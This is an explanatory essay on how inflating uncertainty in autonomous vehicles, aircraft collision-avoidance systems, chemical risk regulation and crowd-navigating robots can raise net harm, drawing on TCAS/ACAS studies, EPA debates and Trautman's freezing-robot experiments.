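# When Extra Caution About Uncertainty Makes an AI System Less Safe

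## What is uncertainty inflation, and how can one tell whether it makes a system safer?

Uncertainty inflation is the practice of making an automated system treat the world as more uncertain, or more dangerous, than its best estimate. Engineers use it as a safety margin in self-driving cars, mobile robots and other machines that move among people. Bridge designers do something similar when they assume heavier loads than any lorry is likely to impose. Unlike a stronger bridge, however, a car whose software assumes extra danger acts on that assumption by braking, swerving or stopping, and other people have to respond.

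A self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h. A parked delivery van hides part of the pavement (engineers call this an occlusion). The car's sensors have detected no pedestrian, but its designers programmed it to allow for one, so it brakes hard. A motorcyclist is riding close behind. If a child runs out from behind the van, the braking may save the child's life. Most of the time nobody is there, and the braking mainly endangers the motorcyclist, who has a few metres to stop. Whether the designers have made the street safer depends on how often each case occurs and how severe the harm could be in each.

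### From sensor readings to a decision

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns the output of cameras and radar into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning picks a manoeuvre, and acting converts it into commands to the brakes and steering. Prediction comes between sensing and planning, because a manoeuvre that is safe now may not be safe in three seconds, when the cyclist ahead has moved. The planner is the part of the system that uses these predictions to choose a manoeuvre.

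*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the equipment that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, separates state uncertainty (where the other aircraft is now, given noisy sensors) from outcome uncertainty (what it will do next). ACAS X, the newest family of these systems, represents both with probabilities. It works from a set of weighted guesses about the current situation, and its model of the future gives the other aircraft random accelerations from a bell curve centred on zero. A best estimate includes an honest statement of uncertainty, so none of this is inflation as long as the bell curve is about as wide as the behaviour of real aircraft warrants. Inflation starts when designers add more uncertainty than that.

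### Three forms of inflation, and the false hazard

The simplest form of uncertainty inflation widens the range of positions predicted for each object the sensors have detected. Suppose that, in the data, cyclists are almost always within half a metre of where they were predicted to be two seconds earlier. A designer who wants an extra margin can make the planner stay at least a full metre from the predicted spot.

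A designer can also add hypothetical hazards to the system's model. These are dangers that no one has observed, like the pedestrian behind the van. Measuring the visible road users more accurately will not remove such a hazard, because that requires a view into the hidden area.

The third form enlarges the set of models the system plans for, called its uncertainty set. A planner uses numbers such as the probability that an oncoming driver will give way. Designers who distrust their estimate of 0.9 can specify only that the value lies between 0.6 and 1, and have the planner choose the action that does best under the worst value in that range. Enlarging the set can never improve the worst case and usually worsens it.

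A false hazard, by contrast, is a danger that the system perceives or predicts by mistake. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air-traffic organisation, calls an advisory "false" if it comes from a phantom track or a malfunction, and a "nuisance" if it concerns a real aircraft that would have kept a sufficient distance anyway. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, reports that the robotaxi company Zoox acknowledged its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". The regulator found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions.

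To a motorcyclist, braking for a false hazard looks the same as braking for a hypothetical one, but the two problems need different remedies. Better sensors and software can remove a false hazard without reducing protection, whereas deleting a hypothetical hazard removes the protection along with the needless braking. Most of the evidence from public roads concerns false hazards, while researchers have studied deliberate inflation mainly in theory and simulation. A crash after mistaken braking shows that needless braking can hurt people, but it doesn't show whether a particular hypothetical pedestrian is worth including.

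### Weighing a risk or capping it

How inflation changes behaviour depends on what the planner does with a risk once it has estimated it. Write *p(a)* for the estimated probability of a collision if the system takes action *a*, *H* for the harm a collision would do, and *c(a)* for everything else the action costs. A planner that weighs risk picks the action with the smallest value of

*p(a)* × *H* + *c(a)*.

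A planner that caps risk sets a limit *δ*, rejects every action with *p(a)* above *δ*, and picks the remaining action with the lowest cost.

Aviation has built systems on both principles. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that airliners have carried since the 1990s, uses limits, though on times and distances rather than probabilities. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines at constant speed. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot about climbing or descending. It chooses the direction that gives the greater vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves a required minimum separation, 400 feet in their example.

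ACAS X weighs the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of an advisory. Its designers describe the encounter as a Markov decision process, which models step-by-step decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They attach a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision, calculates the expected penalty for every action in every state, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up its situation and selects the action with the lowest expected penalty.

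Under the weighing rule, inflating *p(a)* has the same effect as treating collisions as worse than they are. The system favours avoidance more, but *c(a)* still limits this if the designers have included the right things in it. In the street scene, the danger to the motorcyclist counts against braking only if *c(a)* for braking includes it. Under the capping rule, inflation pushes more actions over the limit. When none is left, the system resorts to a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking, stopping or pulling over, and the rule doesn't check whether the fallback is safer than the actions it has ruled out.

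Designers also cannot avoid the problem by setting the limit at zero, because any usable limit permits some risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at some future time. They point out that a car surrounded by other cars has no such action, since nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it.

Greater uncertainty can also delay intervention. In Katz and colleagues' example, when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, the optimal policy is to wait, because it is not yet clear whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. TCAS does something similar, but more crudely. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, report that it withholds a resolution advisory when the other aircraft's track is very uncertain, since an instruction in the wrong direction could be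 worse than none.

### Net safety

The measure that matters is net safety: total expected harm to everyone affected, compared with what would have happened under a stated alternative. In symbols, the gain from a precaution is

Σ (expected harm to party *i* under the alternative − expected harm to party *i* with the precaution),

where the sum runs over every party whose risk changes. A positive total means that the precaution makes things safer overall. It can be positive while the term for one of the parties is strongly negative.

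A claim that caution makes a system safer needs to name the alternative, because there is more than one. A car that brakes hard beside the van may be safer than one that drives past at full speed, and more dangerous than one that eased off 50 metres earlier. The claim also needs to list the people whose safety it covers, because a manufacturer's figures for its own passengers will leave out the motorcyclist. Severity matters because a count of crashes gives a dented bumper the same weight as a dead child. Aviation researchers mostly count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that the chance of such an event being an actual collision is below one in ten.

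The amount and kind of traffic used in a comparison, called exposure, can change the result more than the design does. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters between two TCAS-equipped aircraft in which one pilot ignores the advisory. With the older version 7.0 and a model of US traffic, 9.85% of the original near-collision risk remained. An earlier study of the same version found 23.1% with a model of European traffic. Aircraft in the European model climb and descend more during encounters, which makes their paths harder to predict.

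EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) meets most of these demands. The alternative is TCAS version 7.1, and the exposure is a set of simulated European encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. When pilots follow the advisories, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 16% to 24% and issues about 60% fewer advisories. The report also lists where ACAS Xa does worse. For instance, TCAS is more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system. Fewer alarms and fewer collisions can evidently go together, but the result cannot be credited to restraint alone, because ACAS Xa also has better position data and chooses manoeuvres differently.

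### Unresolved and induced risk

Aviation safety analysts divide the risk that remains after a protective system is installed into two kinds. Unresolved risk comes from collisions that the system fails to prevent, and induced risk comes from collisions that it causes in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. More generally, induced harm is any harm that a protective action causes.

Espindle and colleagues measured both by running 500,000 sampled encounters with and without TCAS. Without it, about 3,100 encounters per million end in a near-collision. The table shows the near-collisions that remain under version 7.1 as a share of that baseline, with the approximate number per million encounters in brackets.

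| Pilots' response | Unresolved | Induced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their advisories | 1.28% (40) | 0.31% (10) | 1.59% |
| One ignores the advisory | 5.34% (166) | 4.27% (132) | 9.61% |

When both pilots comply, TCAS prevents roughly 3,060 near-collisions for every 10 it causes. That ratio assumes a pilot who reacts after five seconds and then accelerates exactly as the designers expected. When Kuchar and Drumm examined real responses to climb advisories around Boston in 2005 and 2006, only 13% met that standard. In 63% of cases the pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way, some of them probably because they could see the other aircraft. The induced share in real traffic is therefore likely to be higher than 0.31%.

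Over-caution can worsen this problem. Kuchar and Drumm warn that pilots may learn to distrust a system that issues unnecessary alerts. If a pilot then ignores an advisory, the encounter moves from the upper row of the table to the lower one, where induced risk is about fourteen times as high. An unnecessary alert can therefore do harm later, when a pilot ignores a correct one.

The baseline matters as much as the ratios. Without the system, about 997 in every 1,000 encounters would have involved no near-collision, and the system could cause one in any of them. If it prevented every near-collision in the baseline but caused one in every 320 harmless encounters, its net benefit would be about zero. The same arithmetic applies to the parked van. Vans that conceal somebody about to step out are surely a small minority, so even a modest danger to following traffic, repeated at every van, can cancel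 a large benefit at the few that do.

Induced risk is easy to count in simulation because the analyst can run each encounter with and without TCAS. A real accident happens only once, so classifying it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. In 2002 a cargo jet and a Russian airliner collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both had been cruising at 36,000 feet. As Kuchar and Drumm recount, the Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, while the cargo crew followed a TCAS command to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,940 feet. If neither had carried TCAS and the controller had given the same order, the cargo jet would probably have stayed level and passed about 1,000 feet above the airliner. The collision counts as induced if that is the alternative, but as unresolved if the alternative is that both aircraft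 hold their course.

Added caution can cause harm in three ways. In paralysis, the planner rejects every way forward, and the vehicle stops where standing still is dangerous or blocks other people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and obstruct traffic. In erratic action, the estimated danger rises above a threshold and then falls back below it, so the vehicle brakes or swerves in ways nobody nearby can anticipate. In risk transfer, the precaution lowers the risk to one party, or of one type of accident, and raises another, as when braking for a pedestrian who may not exist endangers a real motorcyclist.

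## How can a more cautious estimate lead to a more dangerous choice?

A planner chooses by comparing the risks of its options. If designers exaggerate the danger of one option but not the others, the planner may switch to one that is actually more dangerous. A small model of the car and the parked van, using only made-up numbers, shows how.

### One car, two options

The car can drive on or brake. Let *p* be the probability of a real hazard ahead, such as a child about to step out. If the hazard is real and the car drives on, the harm is 100 units. Braking removes that harm completely, but it brings a 0.02 chance that the vehicle behind will hit the car, with harm 5. The expected harm is

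- driving on: *p* × 100
- braking: 0.02 × 5 = 0.1

Braking is therefore safer whenever *p* exceeds 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001. This rule is already cautious. At the threshold, 999 of every 1,000 brakings are unnecessary, but braking is still worthwhile because the remaining one prevents so much harm.

If the designers multiply every estimate of the hazard ahead by 20 but leave the estimate for the rear impact unchanged, the car will brake whenever its original estimate of the hazard exceeds 0.00005.

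In the first case, the cue is spurious. A plastic bag moves beside the van, and the software correctly estimates the chance of a real hazard at 0.0001. With that estimate, the car would drive on, and the expected harm would be 0.01. Inflating the estimate to 0.002 makes the car brake, which raises the expected harm to 0.1. The precaution has added 0.09 to the expected harm, even though the sensors and the software made no mistake.

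Inflation can help when the software underestimates a hazard. Suppose a child's shoe is just visible under the van, and the software estimates the risk at 0.0003 when the true figure is 0.005. Without inflation, the car drives on, and the expected harm is 0.5. With inflation, the estimate rises to 0.006, the car brakes, and the expected harm falls by 0.4 to 0.1.

The harm prevented by braking once for a shoe offsets the harm caused by braking about 4.4 times for a bag (0.4 ÷ 0.09). If spurious cues outnumber underestimated hazards by more than 4.4 to 1, inflating risk estimates increases total harm.

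A factor of 20 is also larger than necessary. Any factor between about 3.4 and 10 would make the car brake for the shoe and ignore the bag. This works only because the software gives the shoe a higher estimate than the bag. If it gave both 0.0003, no factor could make the car brake for one and ignore the other.

Real designs face the same trade-off between needless braking and missed hazards. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake and tests it in simulated crossings. The system braked in 26,276 of the 34,663 cases where braking would have avoided a collision, and missed the other 24.2%. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, or 1.12%. The designers deliberately kept the rate of needless braking low because an emergency stop interrupts whatever the car was doing.

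The simulation contained only about two harmless crossings for every avoidable collision. If harmless crossings were 10,000 times as common as avoidable collisions, the same error rates would produce about 147 needless stops for each collision prevented. With the made-up harms above, those needless stops would cause about 15 units of harm, while preventing the collision would avoid 100, so the brake would still reduce harm overall. It would begin to do more harm than good at roughly 68,000 harmless crossings per avoidable collision.

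### Inflating both risks

If the designers multiply the rear-impact risk by 20 as well, the expected harm of braking becomes 2. The two factors cancel, so the threshold returns to 0.001, and a planner that weighs risks makes the same choices as it did before the designers inflated either estimate.

| Cue | True harm, driving on | True harm, braking | Choice on best estimate | Choice with hazard ahead × 20 | Choice with both risks × 20 |
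|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag (spurious) | 0.01 | 0.1 | Drive on | Brake | Drive on |
| Shoe (underestimated) | 0.5 | 0.1 | Drive on | Brake | Drive on |

Equal inflation does no damage here, but it gives no protection either, since the car drives past the shoe.

A planner that caps risk behaves differently, and can freeze when its estimates are inflated. Suppose it rejects any action with an expected harm above 0.15. On the best estimates for the bag, driving on (0.01) and braking (0.1) both pass. Multiplying both estimates by 20 raises them to 0.2 and 2, so both actions fail, though nothing on the street has changed. The planner then has to use its fallback. If that is an emergency stop, the car brakes even though, by its own inflated estimates, braking is ten times worse than driving on.

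*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a better rule for such cases. Its planner calculates risk as probability times harm and sets a maximum acceptable risk. When no path meets the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and takes the path with the lowest risk cost. If that cost were simply total expected harm, the car would drive past the bag, because the expected harm is 0.2 for driving past and 2 for braking. But the cost also includes terms for fairness between road users and for the worst possible injury, which could make the car brake instead.

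An estimate can also be one-sided because it leaves someone out. If the planner's model contains nobody behind the car, braking appears to carry no risk, and the car brakes for any *p* above zero. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran 683 simulated traffic scenarios with a planner that counted only the car's own risk, only other road users' risk, or both. Compared with counting only the car's risk, counting both cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. Counting only other road users' risk gave the highest total, because it shifted so much risk onto the car. These figures are the planner's own risk scores, not crashes, and the simulated road users did not react to the car. Even so, they show that leaving out either the car or the other road users can raise the total risk.

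### The same mistake in chemical regulation

Nichols and Zeckhauser made the argument about one-sided estimates in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), writing about US agencies that regulate cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave its decision-makers a "plausible upper bound" on each risk instead of a best estimate, to err on the side of safety.

Suppose that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B. To be cautious, assessors overestimate A's danger by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, so regulators will control it more strictly. If the two are competing pesticides and regulators ban B, farmers will switch to A and more people will get cancer.

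Small exaggerations can multiply into large ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors double the expected value of each, the result is 32 times too high. A car's estimate of collision risk is also a product of factors, such as the chance that the object is real, that it will move, and that it will enter the car's path. If four or five engineering teams each added a modest margin, the estimate could be inflated 20-fold, as in the braking model, without anyone having chosen that figure.

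The exaggeration is also likely to be uneven, because assessors have the most room to inflate the risks they know least about. When the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985, critics objected that the change might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher, but for lead it had counted only harms documented at or near everyday levels. Taking both estimates at face value could have blocked a measure that might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. However, even the inflated benzene figure was small, and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall. Car designers are likewise more likely to inflate the danger in front, because nobody can measure the chance that a particular van hides a child, whereas crash records give some idea of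 how often cars are hit from behind.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by how likely each is to be correct. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000. The upper bound makes B look ten times worse, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. Some people would still choose A for a whole population, because if a million people were exposed, A would cause about 100 cancers a year, while B might cause 1,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that this is sensible. They say that if society dreads large disasters, it should openly give them more weight and not change the probabilities.

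According to a volume from the US National Academies, the protective value of conservatism also depends partly on whether people can eliminate the hazards it flags without creating significant new risks. Braking in traffic doesn't meet that condition. American policy has since moved towards the critics. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of May 2025, tells agencies to rely on "overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent", which is a broad exception.

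### When every option carries a risk

Treating all risks equally creates a problem if the rule is to avoid danger rather than weigh it. The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, has weak and strong forms. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form, which holds that a lack of certainty doesn't justify doing nothing. The strong form demands strict controls on any activity that might plausibly harm people or nature, regardless of how little evidence there is or how much the controls cost. Sunstein argues that this form gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction.

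A ban on nuclear power, for example, removes the risk of a reactor accident but may lead a country to burn more coal. The head of the EPA feared that the cost of a strict arsenic limit would close local water companies and leave households using private wells with even more arsenic. In each case the strong principle rules out both the danger and the remedy. The capping planner with equal inflation has the same problem, since it treats both the hazard ahead and the rear impact as unacceptable.

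People nevertheless feel that the principle tells them what to do. Sunstein attributes this to a "narrow viewscreen", meaning that they look at only some of the risks. Software that inflates only the hazard ahead has the same flaw. Braking looks like the precautionary choice as long as the risk to the motorcyclist isn't inflated too.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle against this objection by adding a test of consistency: a rule cannot justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Among the precautions that pass, people should prefer those with smaller drawbacks. For example, the rule "avoid any action that might kill someone" supports hard braking beside the van if the worst possible result behind is a dented bumper, but not if a motorcyclist is close behind. In that case, the designers must look for another precaution,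 such as slowing gently well before the van. The test avoids paralysis only when at least one precaution passes it.

### What the defenders of conservatism would change

Defenders of deliberate caution reply that a best estimate can leave out things that matter. Their arguments change different numbers in the braking model.

Unequal stakes are a reason to change the harm value of 100. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay on the public debate about AI risk, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack. If a child's death should count as 500 units, the braking threshold drops to 0.0002, and the car brakes for the shoe but not for the bag without anyone inflating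 a probability.

The effect on the threshold is the same as multiplying *p* by five, but a higher value on life has to apply to everyone. Suppose that one rear impact in 50 kills the motorcyclist, and that these deaths account for 2 of the 5 units of harm. At the new value those 2 units become 10, the average rear impact does 13 units of harm, and the threshold is 0.02 × 13 ÷ 500 = 0.00052. That is about half the original threshold instead of a fifth, so the car drives past the shoe again.

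Irreversibility similarly justifies treating a death as much worse than a damaged bumper, as long as rear impacts do only repairable damage. Some philosophers would even ignore probabilities in special cases. Steel describes a proposal by Stephen Gardiner to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when four conditions hold: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Hard braking in traffic fails at least the third condition.

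The argument from unknown error changes *p* itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that a calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Write *X* for the harmful event and *A* for "the argument is sound". Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million.

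In the braking model, suppose there is a 1% chance that the software has misunderstood the scene, and that the chance of a hazard is then 0.1. The estimate for the shoe rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, and the car brakes. The same correction raises the rear-impact probability only from 0.02 to about 0.021. This is a good reason to adjust the two sides unequally, because a very low estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. But the estimate for the bag also rises, to about 0.0011, and the car brakes for that too. Whether it should brake for the bag depends on how often the software misreads such scenes.

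In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (1989), Finkel defended the regulators on similar grounds. He observed that five tumours in 50 rats suggest a risk of one in ten but are only weak evidence against a risk several times higher. Assessors also left out some routes of exposure, such as the vapour from a hot shower. The EPA cut its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of nine, but a fuller analysis suggested that an estimate meant to be cautious at the 95% level should have gone up by half.

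Finkel concedes that uneven caution distorts comparisons, and his remedy is close to his opponents'. He wants assessors to publish the full range of possible risks with the likelihood of each, so decision-makers can choose a margin openly. For a car, that would mean keeping the best estimate and the safety margin as separate numbers.

Separate numbers would also make it easier to notice when several people have allowed for the same danger. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the principle in Steel's book applies to the science, the choice of rule and the final decision, and so counts the same harm two or three times. A car company can do this by accident. Its perception team may inflate the chance that a shape is a child, its prediction team the chance that the child will run out, and its planning team the weight given to the child's death, all because hitting a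 child would be terrible. If each team multiplies its number by five, the car will brake for a hazard with one chance in 125,000 of being real.

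## Why do robots freeze in crowds, and is freezing safe?

A robot crossing a busy room can classify every route as unsafe even when its designers have not exaggerated the uncertainty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described this as the freezing robot problem. In complicated enough surroundings, the planner rejects every route, and the robot either stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists. Many engineers blamed excessive uncertainty and tried to reduce it. Trautman and Krause argued that this would not be enough, because the planners did not account for how people in crowds make room for one another.

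### How predictions fill a corridor

Robots have moved among the public since the late 1990s, when a robot called RHINO gave tours of a museum in Bonn. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every such system before 2010 first predicted where people would go and then planned a path to avoid those places. In a simple version, the planner predicts each person's movement separately, assuming that they will keep their current speed and direction apart from random changes. Each step further into the future adds uncertainty, so the region where the person might be keeps growing.

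Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 6 m wide, and the standard deviation of the pedestrian's predicted position grows by 0.5 m per second. The planner must keep the robot outside a disc centred on the predicted position. The disc has a radius of two standard deviations and contains about 86% of the probability. Its radius is 1 m after one second and 3 m after three, when it touches both walls. If the robot and the pedestrian are due to meet in three seconds, the planner can't find a path past the pedestrian.

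One pedestrian will not hold the robot up for long. As they approach each other, the forecast has to cover less time, so the disc at the meeting point shrinks and a gap opens beside the wall. A crowd is harder to pass because several discs together can block the corridor while each is still small. If *n* pedestrians walk abreast and evenly spaced, each disc needs a radius of only 3/*n* metres to complete the barrier, which it reaches in 3/*n* seconds. With six people, the discs block the corridor half a second into the forecast.

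Inflating the uncertainty closes the corridor sooner. If a designer wants each disc to contain 99% of the probability, its radius has to be about three standard deviations instead of two. One pedestrian then blocks the corridor after two seconds, and six block it after a third of a second.

### Freezing with perfect foresight

The obvious remedy is to make the predictions narrower. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), describes two ways engineers have tried this. Some built better models of how individuals walk. Others held the predicted uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would replan before any error mattered.

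To show that neither method can cure freezing in a dense crowd, Trautman considers a robot that knows exactly where everybody will walk. It chooses its own path *r* to minimise a cost

*c*(*r*, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ),

where *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the paths of the *n* pedestrians, and the cost is the length of *r* plus penalties for collisions. Since the pedestrians' paths are fixed, each extra person on the same floor takes up free space. As the floor fills, the lowest cost the robot can achieve rises without limit. Less knowledge cannot help, because a planner that is unsure where people will be cannot do better on average than one that knows.

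In the corridor, six people about half a metre wide and evenly spaced leave gaps of half a metre between them. A robot half a metre wide cannot pass with any margin, however precise its estimates of their positions are. A pedestrian would get through, because two of the six would each move over by 25 cm. Trautman found this behaviour in video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich, where people walking shoulder to shoulder spread out to let someone through from the other direction. A planner that predicts each person's path without reference to the robot cannot predict such a gap, since it opens only if the robot approaches.

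Trautman and Krause prove that a sufficiently dense crowd will freeze any planner that ignores people's reactions, but they do not give the density. Their conclusion that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" freezing is therefore stronger than the proof allows. Trautman accepts that narrower predictions work in thinner crowds, so uncertainty helps determine how many people it takes to freeze a robot, and inflating the uncertainty lowers that number. Sizing the predicted regions from data, as conformal prediction does, can remove excess width but does not account for how people react to the robot.

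### A model in which people make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. Their model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast for each person. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, in which smooth, natural-looking paths are more probable than jerky ones. The team fitted it to recordings of people walking. The model then multiplies the separate forecasts by a term that makes near-collisions improbable:

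P(*r*, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ | *z*) = (1/*Z*) × ψ(*r*, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) × P(*r* | *z*) × P(*f*₁ | *z*) × … × P(*f*ₙ | *z*)

Here *z* stands for everything the sensors have observed so far, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. P(*f*₁ | *z*) is the forecast for the first pedestrian alone, and P(*r* | *z*) is the corresponding forecast for the robot, given its goal. The interaction term ψ is a product with one factor for every pair of travellers at every moment:

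1 − α × exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two travellers at that moment, *h* sets how much distance they keep from each other, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid contact. Trautman based *h* on the closest that real pedestrians came to each other and set α between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two occupy the same spot, so each such moment cuts the probability of that set of paths to a hundredth of what it was. The factor rises to 0.40 at distance *h* and 0.87 at twice that distance.

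The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths for the robot and the people around it. The robot takes the first step of its path, observes how people have moved, and repeats the calculation about ten times a second. An exact solution is impractical, so the software draws random sets of paths from the separate forecasts and weights each set by ψ. When the robot faces the six people, a set in which two of them move over slightly and the robot passes between them can be more probable than one in which it makes a long detour. In that case, the robot goes forward.

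With this planner, the robot moves aside less when the pedestrian's forecast is made more uncertain, whereas the same change could freeze a robot with an ordinary planner. Suppose the robot and a pedestrian are on a collision course, and their paths need to be 0.6 m further apart than their separate forecasts put them. If both forecasts are equally uncertain, the most probable solution has each of them move 0.3 m. Each one's share is proportional to the square of its forecast's standard deviation, so if a designer doubles the pedestrian's standard deviation, the pedestrian's expected share rises to 0.48 m and the robot's falls to 0.12 m. This follows from the formula, and Trautman's experiments did not test it.

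Trautman first tested the planners on ten scenes from the Zurich video, giving each one the start and destination of a real pedestrian and comparing their routes. The cooperative planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a noncooperative planner, whose predictions assumed that nobody would react to the robot. The noncooperative planner usually took a wide route around the crowd, but it came within 8 pixels of someone in one scene and 11 in another. A person's shoulders were about 13 pixels wide. The cooperative planner never came closer than 12 pixels. However, the people in the video could not react to a robot, and they had already made room for the pedestrian it replaced.

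### The cafeteria experiments

Trautman's team spent about three months sending a robot through a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology to find out whether people would make room for it. The robot was about the size of a human torso, with a sun hat and a tablet computer for a face. It had to travel 6 m between the pizza counter, the buffet and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the lunchtime crowd, which ranged from almost nobody to about one person per square metre. The software accounted for the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

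*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) compared two cooperative planners with a noncooperative planner, a reactive planner and human operators using a remote control, over 488 runs. The simpler cooperative planner assumed that each person had one known destination, while the other allowed for several, such as the pizza counter followed by the till. The noncooperative planner had the more detailed forecasts of destinations but assumed that nobody would react to the robot.

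The team could not let the robot hit anyone, so they counted a run as unsafe if Trautman, who followed a few metres behind, had to stop the robot because a collision seemed imminent. A collision was considered imminent when the robot had come within a metre of a person or wall and nothing was happening to avoid a collision.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 (63%) |
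| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Reactive | 80 | Counted as safe by design |
| Human operator | 85 | Counted as safe by design |

The noncooperative planner was less safe as well as slower. Because it could find no path through the crowd, it often moved the robot slowly along the walls, which the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting. Its times were respectable on the runs it finished, but it tended to finish only when the crowd happened to leave an opening.

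The raw percentages overstate the cooperative planners' safety advantage because those planners faced thinner crowds. In Trautman's data, 19% of the several-destination planner's runs fell into the four densest bands, compared with 46% of the noncooperative planner's runs. If the several-destination planner had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, with the same failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. The noncooperative planner's rate of unsafe runs would then be about twice as high, instead of more than three times as high. The person deciding when to stop the robot had also designed the cooperative planners and knew which planner was running.

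The experiment tested the effect of leaving out people's reactions, so these results do not show that inflated uncertainty is dangerous. The noncooperative planner used only the most probable path for each person and ignored the spread around it. Trautman argues that a planner using the full spread would have done even worse in dense crowds, but the team did not test one.

The reactive planner, by contrast, capped the risk of collision. It drove straight towards the goal and chose among six speeds from 0 to 0.3 m/s. At each step it predicted the crowd half a second ahead, discarded every speed with an estimated collision probability above 0.3, and took the fastest that remained. If none remained, it stopped. In dense crowds it hardly moved until people had left, and it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. Freezing delayed the robot here, but there was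 no measured difference in safety, because the team had tuned the risk limit until the planner was always safe.

Human operators were faster than every planner at all densities. The 2013 paper reports that the several-destination planner performed comparably with them in crowds near one person per square metre. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015), the journal version, lowers that density to about 0.8, which fits the data better. Four of the planner's nine runs near 0.8 were unsafe, as were all five runs at higher densities. The planner was therefore comparable to human operators in travel time but not in safety.

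Trautman and colleagues also observed that nobody could tell whether the stationary reactive robot was switched off or waiting for them. The cooperative robot turned on the spot while it looked for a way through, which made its intention easier to understand. A slow robot standing among pedestrians is a minor obstacle, but a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is a much more serious one.

### Who has to step aside?

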